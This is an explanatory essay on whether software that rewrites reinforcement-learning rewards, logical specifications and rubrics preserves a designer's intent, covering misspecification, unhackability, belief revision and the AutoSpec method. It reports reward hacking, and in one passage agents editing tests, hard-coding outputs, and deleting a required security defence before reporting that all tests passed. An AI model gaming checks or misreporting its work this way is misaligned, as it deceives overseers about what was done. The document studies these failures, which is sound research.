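# Can automated rewriting of a task specification preserve what the designer meant?

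## What is a task specification, and why would a machine rewrite one?

A task specification is an explicit statement of what an automated system should do. It may be a function that assigns numerical scores, a formula in a logic, or a page of written instructions. Learning systems depend heavily on it because they improve by trial and error against the measure of success the designer supplies. When training goes badly, the designer can change the learning method or the specification. Designers have long rewritten specifications by hand. Software can now do this too, and the designer may then want to know whether the new specification still describes the task they had in mind.

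### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some state, and the agent takes an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy world called Hungry Thirsty to study how people write rewards. The agent moves about a four-by-four grid for 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. The agent can step in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and when the agent is not thirsty. At every step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. The designer wants it to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

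The state here is the agent's position plus two facts, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from one run. The agent's goal in training is a high discounted return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

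The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a run with rewards 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has a return of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴, or about 1.39. The most direct reward function for Hungry Thirsty gives 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. This reward function is sparse because an untrained agent will receive almost nothing but zeros. A dense reward function also rewards intermediate steps, such as quenching thirst.

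### Rewards, formulas and instructions

A reward function ranks trajectories by return, while a logical specification divides them into those that satisfy it and those that don't. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) defines a logical specification as a function from trajectories to true or false, and the agent's job is to maximize the probability of "true". These specifications are usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not" (¬).

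| Operator | Symbol | True at a given step if | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | □p, or G p | p holds at that step and at every later one | □¬(hungry and thirsty): the agent is never both at once |
| eventually | ◇p, or F p | p holds at that step or at some later one | ◇¬hungry: the agent gets a meal at some point |
| until | p U q | q holds at that step or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬at-food U ¬thirsty: the agent keeps away from the food until it is free of thirst |

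Operators can be combined. For example, the formula □(thirsty → ◇¬thirsty) requires every spell of thirst to end. "Thirsty" is a predicate, and a labelling function determines in which raw states each predicate is true. This function is trivial to write for a grid, but for a robot with cameras it is a separate engineering problem. If the predicates are badly defined, the specification is wrong even when the formula is correct. Formulas are also poorly suited to matters of degree. "As many fed steps as possible" has no yes-or-no answer, so the designer has to replace it with a pattern or threshold.

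For agents built on language models, the specification is mostly prose. For a newsletter post by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the companies that build training tasks for those labs. These tasks consist of a written prompt and a grader, which may be a set of software tests or a second language model that scores the attempt against a rubric (a list of written criteria).

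### Intent, specification and training signal

A specification expresses the designer's intent, which also includes preferences that nobody wrote down. The agent learns from the training signal, which consists of numbers. A hand-written reward function can be both the specification and the training signal, but a formula or an instruction cannot, so someone has to derive a signal from it.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for automatic reward writing, illustrates its terms with a robot arm. The intended behaviour is to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The written description is "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker." The reward function adds up rewards for reaching, lifting and holding. The description already omits the two seconds, which creates a gap between intent and specification, because an arm that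 holds the cube for an instant has arguably satisfied it.

The gap between specification and signal is easiest to see in programming tasks, where the description is in English and the signal comes from tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of a benchmark of software repairs. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentions, so valid repairs failed on the import. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description omitted.

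A reward signal can also diverge from the designer's intent when the specification looks reasonable. The comparison of reward-writing methods includes a simulated humanoid benchmark with a ready-made reward for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of that reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both were also authors. Still, two scripted policies earned comparable reward without walking, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place.

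### Why training fails

If the agent in Hungry Thirsty ends its training still hungry most of the time, the specification may be right but give too little guidance. An agent that begins by acting at random must, by luck, drink, cross the grid and eat before thirst returns. Until it does, no action looks better than any other. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give this as the reason practitioners seldom use sparse rewards, even though they are simple. Language models have the same problem. Barber and Denain explain that common training algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at one task, so they learn nothing from a task if every attempt fails. Logical specifications can also be too coarse to guide learning. The remedy is to add structure, such as a subgoal.

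A specification may also require something that no policy can do. If a wall seals off the water, the agent cannot stay fed for long, however much guidance it gets. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, study the programming version, in which no program can satisfy both the description and the tests. They altered the tests of real repair tasks to contradict the descriptions. Language models then translated each side separately into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. With GPT-5.6 Sol as translator, the system proved for 51.1% of the altered tasks that the two translations could not both hold. Such a proof does not show that the translations are faithful, but a manual audit found 52 of 60 certificates faithful. Rewriting a task of this kind requires somebody to choose what to give up.

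The remaining possibility is that the specification asks for the wrong thing. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define this exactly. Let r be the designer's true reward, which nobody can observe, and r̂ the written one. Let J_r(π) be the expected return of policy π under r. The written reward is misspecified if

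J_r(π*_r̂) < J_r(π*_r),

where π*_r̂ and π*_r are the best policies under the written and the true reward. In their example a designer wants traffic to flow and rewards high average speed, and the cars learn to block the on-ramps so that few others can join. Extra guidance towards that objective would only produce the blockade sooner. The objective itself has to change, and a rewrite that stays faithful to the old specification has failed.

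A low success rate can mean that a task is faulty or that it is merely hard. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% were found to have serious faults in the tests or the description. Nothing in the failure counts distinguished these from the problems that were merely hard. One company founder similarly told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero may be infeasible unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

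High success rates are no more reliable. Agents that face contradictory programming tasks often edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. In one case that Biyani and Dvijotham describe, an agent got a perfect score on an impossible task by deleting a security defence it had been told to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

In a world as small as Hungry Thirsty, the designer can tell the cases apart using value iteration, a planning method that computes a near-optimal policy for a given reward without any learning. If that policy keeps the agent fed, the reward is sound and the failure comes from the learner. If it does not, the designer can run value iteration again with the number of fed steps as the reward, to see whether any policy would do better. But this requires a complete model of the environment and a correct measure of success, and people who rewrite specifications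 professionally usually have neither.

### Rewriting by hand

In practice, designers train an agent, measure what it does, judge what went wrong, rewrite the specification and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same in all eight of the driving publications that described their process. In each case, the designers had written a weighted sum of features and adjusted it until the trained policy satisfied them.

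Booth and colleagues tested what this process does to the reward, first without people. A reward function for Hungry Thirsty needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and the researchers generated 5,196 such functions. They trained ten agents on each and ranked the functions by how many fed steps the agents achieved during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings barely agreed, though they should have if good rewards were good because they described the task well. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. Among four learning algorithms, compared on a smaller set of 107 functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The researchers call this overfitting, meaning that a reward does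 better than others under the settings on which someone tuned it and worse than them elsewhere. So a revision that raises the score may not describe the task any better, and may only suit a setting such as the learning rate.

Thirty participants, mostly doctoral students, then had an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid. On average, they each tried 4.1 different reward functions. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had an optimal policy that matched the real task. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of the participants had specified a different task from the one they were given.

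One of them scored the four conditions by how pleasant each seemed: −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Each number is sensible alone, but an agent that stands at the water and drinks can collect 0.3 at every step, for a total of about 26 over 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. Walking to the food can take nine steps, and the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving without thirst. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. About 83% of participants reasoned about states one at a time this way, while 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

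The result is awkward for anyone who rewrites specifications because the grid task did not need dense rewards. Every available algorithm could learn from a simple count of the steps on which the agent was fed, yet 97% of participants added other rewards as guidance, and many of them changed the objective by doing so.

The overfitting figure from this part of the study, 68% of only 22 participants, deserves more caution. It counts anyone who had tried and discarded a reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. With several discarded rewards and three algorithms, a participant could easily be counted as overfitting. The whole study also uses a single toy world.

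More recently, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proposed a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The person says which trajectory is better in each of several pairs, and the score runs from −1 to 1 according to how often the reward function ranks the pairs the same way. Eleven practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, and they picked good ones more often when they could see the score.

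Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then had another eleven people tune a reward from scratch, for a simulated lunar lander with eight weights. All of them could see the returns that their current weights gave to 15 pairs of clips, which an expert had already judged. Six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of that advantage is very uncertain. People made about 44 adjustments each with the score and 50 without, so the amount of work hardly changed. This was also a less demanding version of the loop, since nobody had to train an agent between edits.

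### Handing the loop to software

The argument for automation is that fifty adjustments, with a training run after each, would take a person weeks on a harder problem, and that many experts in medicine or energy, according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, lack the skill to make them at all. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* brings 14 published methods into one framework, and most follow the same routine. A language model writes candidate rewards as program code, software trains a policy on each, and the results go back to the model for another round. The paper's example budget of five rounds with ten candidates each produces fifty reward functions for a single task.

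The routine has stages for generating, checking, training, evaluating and selecting, but none for diagnosis. If the language model diagnoses the old reward at all, it does so when it reads the scores and comments from the last round. It can write a new reward without first determining whether the old one was too sparse, impossible or wrong.

Methods differ in how often they rewrite the specification. According to *Reward Engine* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators for agents that use software tools, the reward-writing systems Eureka and Text2Reward keep the reward fixed during a training run and revise it between runs. A designer could therefore at least read the new version before training resumes. Another system, EvoRubrics, updates its rubrics at every training step.

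## What could "preserving intent" mean formally?

If software revises a rubric at every training step, as EvoRubrics does, nobody reads each version before the agent learns from it, so any check that the task is still the right one must be one a program can run. This rules out the most natural definition of a correct specification. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a formula sound if it admits only behaviours the user intends, complete if it admits all of them, and correct if it is both. They note that no program can check this, because only the user knows which behaviours are intended.

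Workable definitions compare the new specification with something a program can access. All the definitions below use the old specification except the last, which uses a record of the designer's opinions about particular cases. Each has a degenerate case, a useless rewrite that still passes, and a single example can test all the definitions.

Suppose an office robot starts each run in the kitchen with a cup. The run ends with the cup on desk 1, 2 or 3, still in the kitchen, or broken on the floor. The designer writes "deliver the cup to any of the three desks", or in temporal logic ◇(d₁ ∨ d₂ ∨ d₃), where ◇ means "eventually", ∨ means "or", and dᵢ is true when the cup is on desk i. The designer also wants the person at desk 3 to get a cup sometimes, but nobody wrote this down because nobody thought that a robot might never deliver to one of the desks.

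### Comparing the runs that pass

Call the old specification φ and the new one φ′, and write τ ⊨ φ for "trajectory τ satisfies φ". The new specification is a strengthening of the old if, for every trajectory τ,

τ ⊨ φ′ ⇒ τ ⊨ φ.

A strengthened specification φ′ still rules out everything the original φ ruled out, so an agent that meets φ′ on 90% of its runs meets φ on at least 90%. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that their rewriting method strengthens specifications in this sense, and they call the property soundness. The formula "false" is a degenerate case. It strengthens every specification because no trajectory satisfies it, so none can satisfy it while violating the original.

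"Deliver to desk 1" is a strengthening that somebody might actually adopt. The proof that it implies the original task takes one line, because a cup on desk 1 is a cup on one of the three desks. But a robot that learns this task perfectly will never serve desk 3, so it won't do what the designer wanted.

Software could produce this rewrite through a step that has a legitimate purpose. One step of the method by Ambadkar and colleagues collects the points in the goal region that sampled runs reached, draws the smallest convex shape around them, and discards the rest of the region. It is meant to remove places the agent cannot reach, such as a blocked room. But if a half-trained robot has so far reached only desk 1, the same step leaves only a patch around desk 1. The success rate then rises, so the method keeps the change.

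Strengthening fails here because the wish concerns the whole set of runs rather than any single run. No delivery to desk 1 is a mistake on its own, but it is a mistake if none of the runs goes to desk 3. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys requirements of this type, called hyperproperties, which concern relations between several runs. They are common in computer security, where they include limits on information flow and where the danger of strengthening is familiar. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that a set of runs can have a hyperproperty that a smaller set inside it lacks, so developers can refine a secure system into an insecure one.

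The designer could avoid this problem by counting a whole week of deliveries as one trajectory. "Desk 3 gets a cup at some point" is then an ordinary formula, and every strengthening will keep it, provided somebody thought to write it into the old specification.

A weakening reverses the implication:

τ ⊨ φ ⇒ τ ⊨ φ′.

A weakening still allows everything the old specification allowed, and it is the relation to look for when no policy can satisfy the old specification. The degenerate case is "true", which every trajectory satisfies. In the office example, "take the cup out of the kitchen" is a weakening. The robot can still serve desk 3, but it can also drop the cup in the corridor.

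Expert reviewers can miss that a specification is almost as weak as "true". Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. An automated test found the gap by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

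If intent were simply a set of acceptable runs, then, in the terms of Dai and colleagues, strengthening a sound specification would keep it sound, and weakening a complete one would keep it complete. Only an equivalent formula, which permits exactly the same runs as the original, is sure to preserve both properties.

Papers use "sound" for different properties, though, so a claim that a rewrite is sound means little until one knows which implication the proof establishes. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, also prove "soundness" for their rewriting method, but their definition includes weakening. Their specifications have the form A → G, where A is what the system may assume about its environment and G is what it must guarantee in return. The theorem states that the new A and the new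 G are each no stronger than before. Weakening G makes the implication easier to satisfy, but weakening A makes it harder, so the new specification may be neither weaker nor stronger than the old one. Lahiri calls a specification sound when it rejects no valid behaviour, a property Dai and colleagues call completeness.

### Comparing what scores well

Rewards allow finer comparisons because they rank policies. In the office example, a policy amounts to five probabilities, one for each place the cup can end up. The table gives the old reward and two rewrites.

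| Where the cup ends up | Old reward | Rewrite: desk 1 only | Rewrite: breakage forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Desk 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Desk 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Still in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| In pieces | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Let R be the old reward, R′ the new one, and J_R(π) the expected return of policy π under R. One possible requirement is that both rewards have the same optimal policies:

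argmax_π J_R′(π) = argmax_π J_R(π).

Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state, meets this requirement. The desk-1-only reward does not, because always serving desk 3 is optimal under the old reward and worthless under the new one. The definition therefore rules out a rewrite that strengthening allowed. It doesn't help the person at desk 3 much, because training produces only one optimal policy, and "always desk 1" was already optimal under the old reward.

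The breakage-forgiven reward is the degenerate case of this definition. It keeps the same optimal policies but changes how the others rank, so a robot that cannot yet deliver the cup reliably now scores higher by smashing it than by leaving it in the kitchen. This would be harmless if training always reached an optimum, but it often doesn't.

A stricter requirement is that the two rewards put all policies in the same order. For every pair of policies π₁ and π₂,

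J_R′(π₁) > J_R′(π₂) ⇔ J_R(π₁) > J_R(π₂).

This criterion protects agents at every stage of training. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), it holds exactly when the rewards differ by a combination of three operations: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Doubling the old reward is a trivial way to meet the criterion, and it leaves the designer's omission in place. If the old reward was for the wrong behavior, no rewrite that meets the criterion can correct it.

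Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for something looser. They call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other, that is, if there are no π₁ and π₂ with

J_R(π₁) < J_R(π₂) and J_R′(π₁) > J_R′(π₂).

A tie under one reward may be a strict preference under the other. This seems like the right amount of freedom for a rewrite that omits or adds details. The degenerate case is a reward that gives every outcome the same number. All policies tie under it, so it never reverses a preference and is unhackable with every other reward.

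Among the five policies that always do the same thing, the desk-1-only reward turns some strict preferences into ties and some ties into strict preferences, but it reverses none. It can reverse preferences once policies that act at random are included. For example, one robot might always serve desk 2, while another serves desk 1 with probability 3/4 and breaks the cup otherwise. They score 1 and 0.5 under the old reward but 0 and 0.5 under the desk-1-only reward, which therefore ranks the second robot higher.

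Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial (meaning that all policies tie), they rank every policy identically. The looser definition therefore adds only the trivial case to the strict one.

The proof is short for policies that can remember a coin toss. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Consider a mixture that tosses a weighted coin at the start of each run and follows the best policy with probability λ, otherwise the worst. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum, so any other policy π scores the same as the mixture at some weight α under R and at some weight β under R′. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other, a reversal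 that unhackability rules out. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the rankings coincide. The cup-breaking robot comes from this construction. "Always desk 2" has α = 1 under the old reward and β = ½ under the new one, so the halfway mixture has λ = ¾.

The result also holds for policies without memory, but the argument is harder because mixing the action probabilities at each step differs from choosing a policy at the outset. It still holds when only near-optimal policies are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones.

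For finite sets of policies, however, a reward function always has a non-trivial unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable with respect to the owner's reward. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms is worth more to the owner than cleaning the attic but earns no reward.

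*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues for a threshold instead, under which hacking has occurred only if the true reward falls below some level. Skalse and colleagues partly agree. Their definition counts a policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward as a failure, although training on the proxy would rarely find such a policy. As they put it, an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Two rewards can therefore meet the definition of hackable even if no hacking occurs.

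Rewriting poses a further difficulty because unhackability is not transitive. Suppose the designer, if pressed, would value a delivery to desk 3 at 2 and other deliveries at 1. Among the five fixed policies, those values are unhackable with the old reward, and the old reward is unhackable with the desk-1-only rewrite. Yet the designer's values and the rewrite rank desks 1 and 3 in opposite orders. Software that checked each version only against the previous one could therefore pass every check and still produce a reward that reverses some of the designer's preferences.

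Bounded loss gives up on matching rankings and asks how much the change could cost. For a tolerance ε, every policy π*_R′ that is optimal under the new reward must satisfy

J_R(π*_R) − J_R(π*_R′) ≤ ε.

This is the earlier test for a misspecified reward, with a tolerance added and the old written reward used in place of the true one. It allows real changes while limiting how much return is lost under the old reward, and *STARC* (2023) derives limits of this kind from a numerical distance between rewards. The desk-1-only rewrite passes with ε = 0 because its best policy always serves desk 1, which earns the full return of 1 under the old reward. The test becomes trivial when ε is too large. Returns under the old reward range from −1 to 1, so with ε = 2 every rewrite passes, including one that rewards the robot for breaking cups.

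### Asking the designer

All of these tests treat the old specification as the standard. That specification doesn't mention desk 3, so a rewrite can match it perfectly and still lead to a robot that never goes there. Choosing different rewards would not have solved this either. If deliveries to the three desks have rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, a robot that divides its deliveries among them receives a weighted average of the three, which cannot exceed the largest. Always serving the desk with the highest reward is therefore at least as good as any mixture, so no choice of rewards makes "mostly desks 1 and 2, sometimes desk 3" strictly best.

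Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current step, cannot express most tasks that balance several objectives, take account of risk, or concern what could happen as well as what does. The designer could add a counter to the state that records how long desk 3 has waited, and reward the robot for keeping it low, but they would only think of this if they already knew what was missing.

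The remaining definition brings the designer in directly. The designer judges a finite list of trajectories τ₁, …, τₙ, and the new specification has to agree:

τᵢ ⊨ φ′ ⇔ the designer accepts τᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

For a reward, the judgements can be comparisons between pairs of trajectories, and the reward has to rank each pair as the designer did. This is the only test that the old specification can fail. For example, "Deliver to desk 1" fails if the list includes a delivery to desk 3 that the designer accepted.

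How much this protects depends on which cases are on the list. If every case is a single run, the original "any of the three desks" passes them all, even though it lets the robot serve desk 1 forever. To reveal the designer's wish, someone would have to show them a log of fifty deliveries, all to desk 1. The degenerate rewrite memorises the list, giving the right verdict on the n judged cases and accepting everything else.

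Well-chosen cases can still reveal a lot about what the user meant. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could be [1, 3, 4] if the user wants every repeated number gone. Asking the user which result is right settles the question. The TiCoder system looks for inputs on which several candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which outputs are right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

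The same idea would work well on a rewrite. The old and new office specifications disagree about deliveries to desk 3, so a tool that searched for disagreements would find that case and present it to the designer, who would object. The tool would find nothing to present if it had only the original specification, or if every candidate shared the same omission.

Asking people is slow, so researchers often use substitutes. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026), a language model writes test inputs for each written requirement, and a proof tool checks the candidate specification against the tests. This can catch a specification that contradicts the text, but it is unlikely to reveal a preference that the text omits, because the tests come from the text. Dai and colleagues face a similar limit when they measure their own results, because they define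 correctness over every intended behaviour but measure it on a sample. They count a specification as complete if it accepts a set of reference input-output pairs, and as sound if it rejects the outputs of deliberately broken programs.

### Making the smallest change

Strengthening and weakening allow "false" and "true" because they fix the direction of a change but not its size. An obvious remedy is to require the smallest change that works. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this idea since the 1980s as belief revision. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave the field its standard framework, known as AGM. Two of them had earlier studied how legal codes change, a problem fairly close to amending a specification.

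As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out, AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences K that contains all its own logical consequences. Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes a sentence p along with whatever would bring it back. Revision adds a sentence and removes enough others to keep the set consistent. A postulate called Recovery keeps contraction small:

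K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Recovery requires that whoever removes p from K and then puts it back gets all of K again. If K is a list of requirements, a designer who has to drop one of two unrelated requirements cannot drop both, because restoring the first would not restore the second. Recovery therefore excludes "true" in cases like this, whereas weakening allowed it.

Recovery also has odd consequences. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter.

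The larger problem is that there are usually several ways to remove a sentence while keeping as much as possible. AGM handles this with a selection function, which picks the best options. A central theorem shows that an operation satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when some selection function generates it. Since any selection function generates such an operation, the postulates don't determine which option is best.

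The situation is worse for revision. *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, by Rott, shows that if one change counts as smaller than another only when the sentences it alters are a proper subset of those the other alters, then no candidate revision is a smaller change than any other. Suppose K contains "not p", and K₁ and K₂ are two different consistent revisions that contain p. One of them, say K₂, contains a sentence q that K₁ lacks. Then K₂ keeps the old belief "not p, or q", which K₁ loses, but K₂ also gains the new belief "p and q", which K₁ lacks. Each revision changes something that the other leaves alone, so neither is closer to K. All the candidates are equally minimal, even one that discards everything except p and its consequences.

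"Closest" needs a further measure, and the result depends on which measure is used. Suppose the robot currently takes 60% of cups to desk 1, 35% to desk 2 and 5% to desk 3, and software must cut the task to two desks to make it learnable. Each of the three possible rewrites drops one desk, and set inclusion does not rank them. A natural measure is how many current deliveries a rewrite would forbid. By that measure, the smallest change is to drop desk 3, the desk the designer would most mind losing. Giving desk 3 extra weight would avoid this, but that weight would encode the preference the designer did not write down.

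Wording matters too, even between specifications that permit the same behaviour. Suppose two designers each want a robot to put cups on desks 2 and 3 every morning. One writes "desk 2 gets a cup" and "desk 3 gets a cup". The other writes "desk 2 gets a cup" and "desk 3 gets a cup exactly when desk 2 does". Then desk 2 falls vacant, and each designer replaces the first sentence with "desk 2 gets no cup" and keeps the second. The first robot still serves desk 3, but the second no longer does. Any definition that compares only the permitted runs misses this difference, because it treats the two original specifications as identical. The encyclopedia has the same puzzle about two people who agree on how a politician will vote.

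Practical methods also have to choose a measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair a written reward by adding a learned correction, and they penalise large corrections during training. Where the old reward already ranked a pair of trajectories as the person did, they penalise corrections to either. Where it ranked the pair wrongly, they penalise corrections only to the trajectory the person preferred, which pushes the method to lower the reward for the other. This assumes that designers mostly err by rewarding bad behaviour too highly. The assumption fits most published cases of reward hacking, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let both penalties fade over successive rounds in case it is wrong.

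## Can a specification be made easier to learn without permitting anything new?

Strengthening a specification permits nothing new, but the result may be impossible to satisfy, as "false" is, so a useful method also needs some evidence that an agent can learn the new task. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar and colleagues released in December 2025, rewrites the part of a logical specification on which an agent is failing and trains a policy for the rewritten part. According to its pseudocode, it keeps the rewrite only if that policy succeeds often enough, which rules out "false" because no policy can satisfy it.

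A stricter task can be easier to learn, although it is never easier to do. If φ′ strengthens φ, the success rates of every policy π satisfy

P_π(φ′) ≤ P_π(φ).

The best possible success rate can therefore only fall or stay the same, but a particular learner can still reach a higher rate in a limited amount of training. The learner trains on a reward that software derives from the specification, and a more detailed specification can make that reward more informative.

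### Tasks as graphs

AutoSpec accepts specifications in SpectRL, a language from *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020). The user writes what the agent has to do, and software works out the rewards. The language has four constructions, and each corresponds to a simple operation on a graph.

| Construction | A run satisfies it if | Operation on the graph |
|---|---|---|
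| achieve b | it eventually reaches a state where b holds | draw an edge from the start to a vertex for the region where b holds |
| φ ensuring b | it satisfies φ, and b holds in every state along the way | add b as a condition on every edge of φ's graph |
| φ₁; φ₂ | it satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂ | draw edges from the final vertices of φ₁'s graph to the first subgoals of φ₂'s |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | it satisfies at least one of them | merge the starting vertices of the two graphs |

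For example, a robot arm's task might be to get near a block, hold it, lift it, and bring it to a target, which takes four "achieve" clauses in sequence.

SpectRL covers only tasks that a run can complete in finite time. It cannot express □(thirsty → ◇¬thirsty), since no finite part of a run shows that every future spell of thirst will end. For the same reason, an "ensuring" condition applies only until the task is complete. If a robot must deliver a cup while ensuring that the cup stays intact, it can break the cup after delivery and still satisfy the specification.

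*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows how to translate any SpectRL formula into such a graph. Each vertex stands for a region of the state space. Each edge is a reach-and-avoid task, in which the agent must get from one region to the next while staying in the states that the edge marks as safe. A run satisfies the graph if it follows a path from the starting vertex to a final one and completes the task on every edge. The paper proves that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies the graph.

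The paper's main example is a three-by-three grid of rooms. The agent starts at the bottom left and must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. The graph has four edges, two for each route, but contains no information about walls. In this world, the agent can't go directly from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, and it can discover that only by trying.

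Their learner, DiRL, trains a separate policy for each edge and estimates how often it succeeds. It then treats −log(success rate) as the edge's length and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to look for the shortest path. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the rates, so the shortest path has the highest product of success rates. That product is a lower bound on the probability that the whole run satisfies the specification. In their tests, the training DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges.

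### Rewriting one edge at a time

Success rates for single edges make it possible to locate a failure, which the usual routine for automatic reward writing does not attempt. AutoSpec takes a SpectRL specification, a learner such as DiRL and a required success rate p, and works through the graph as follows:

1. Translate the specification into a graph and let the learner train a policy for each edge.
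2. Find an edge whose policy succeeds less often than p, and sample runs of that policy.
3. Try four kinds of rewrite in a fixed order, from small adjustments of regions to changes in the graph's shape, and train a new policy for each.
4. Adopt the first rewrite whose policy succeeds more often than p, retrain on the new graph, and go on to the next edge. If no rewrite passes, leave the edge as it was.

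AutoSpec finds the edge that fails, but it tries rewrites in a fixed order instead of diagnosing why the edge fails. If shrinking the goal region passes, AutoSpec never tries adding a waypoint, even where a waypoint would have given up less of what the designer wanted. It also never undoes a rewrite once the agent has become more skilled.

The central theorem is that AutoSpec's output strengthens its input. Because formulas and graphs are equivalent, Ambadkar and colleagues prove this by showing, for each kind of rewrite, that every run satisfying the new graph also satisfies the old one. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026), a summary of thesis work, describes the result as a guarantee that the refined specification "remains true to the user's original intent". The theorem guarantees only that no forbidden run has become acceptable. It does not establish how many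 acceptable runs have become forbidden, which in AutoSpec usually depends on where a failing policy happened to go.

### Shrinking the goal and the safe area

The first rewrite, SeqRefine, changes two regions at once. Let b be the region the agent has to reach and c the area it has to stay in. The new regions are

b′ = b ∩ hull(states in b that the sampled runs reached),

c′ = c \ hull(last k states of the runs that ended outside c),

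where "hull" means the smallest convex shape around a set of points. The proof is immediate. Both new regions lie inside the old ones, so a run that reaches b′ without leaving c′ has also reached b without leaving c.

To test the goal-shrinking half, Ambadkar and colleagues used nine rooms and a goal region that included a blocked room. Shrinking the goal raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. The gain probably comes from the training set-up, since the original task was to reach any point in the region, and including a blocked room does not make the other points harder to reach. In training, the software picks a random goal position from the region and gives the agent its distance and direction. While the region includes the blocked room, some of those positions are impossible to reach. The rewrite therefore fixed a problem in how the software turned the specification into training, and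 the designer of this task lost nothing.

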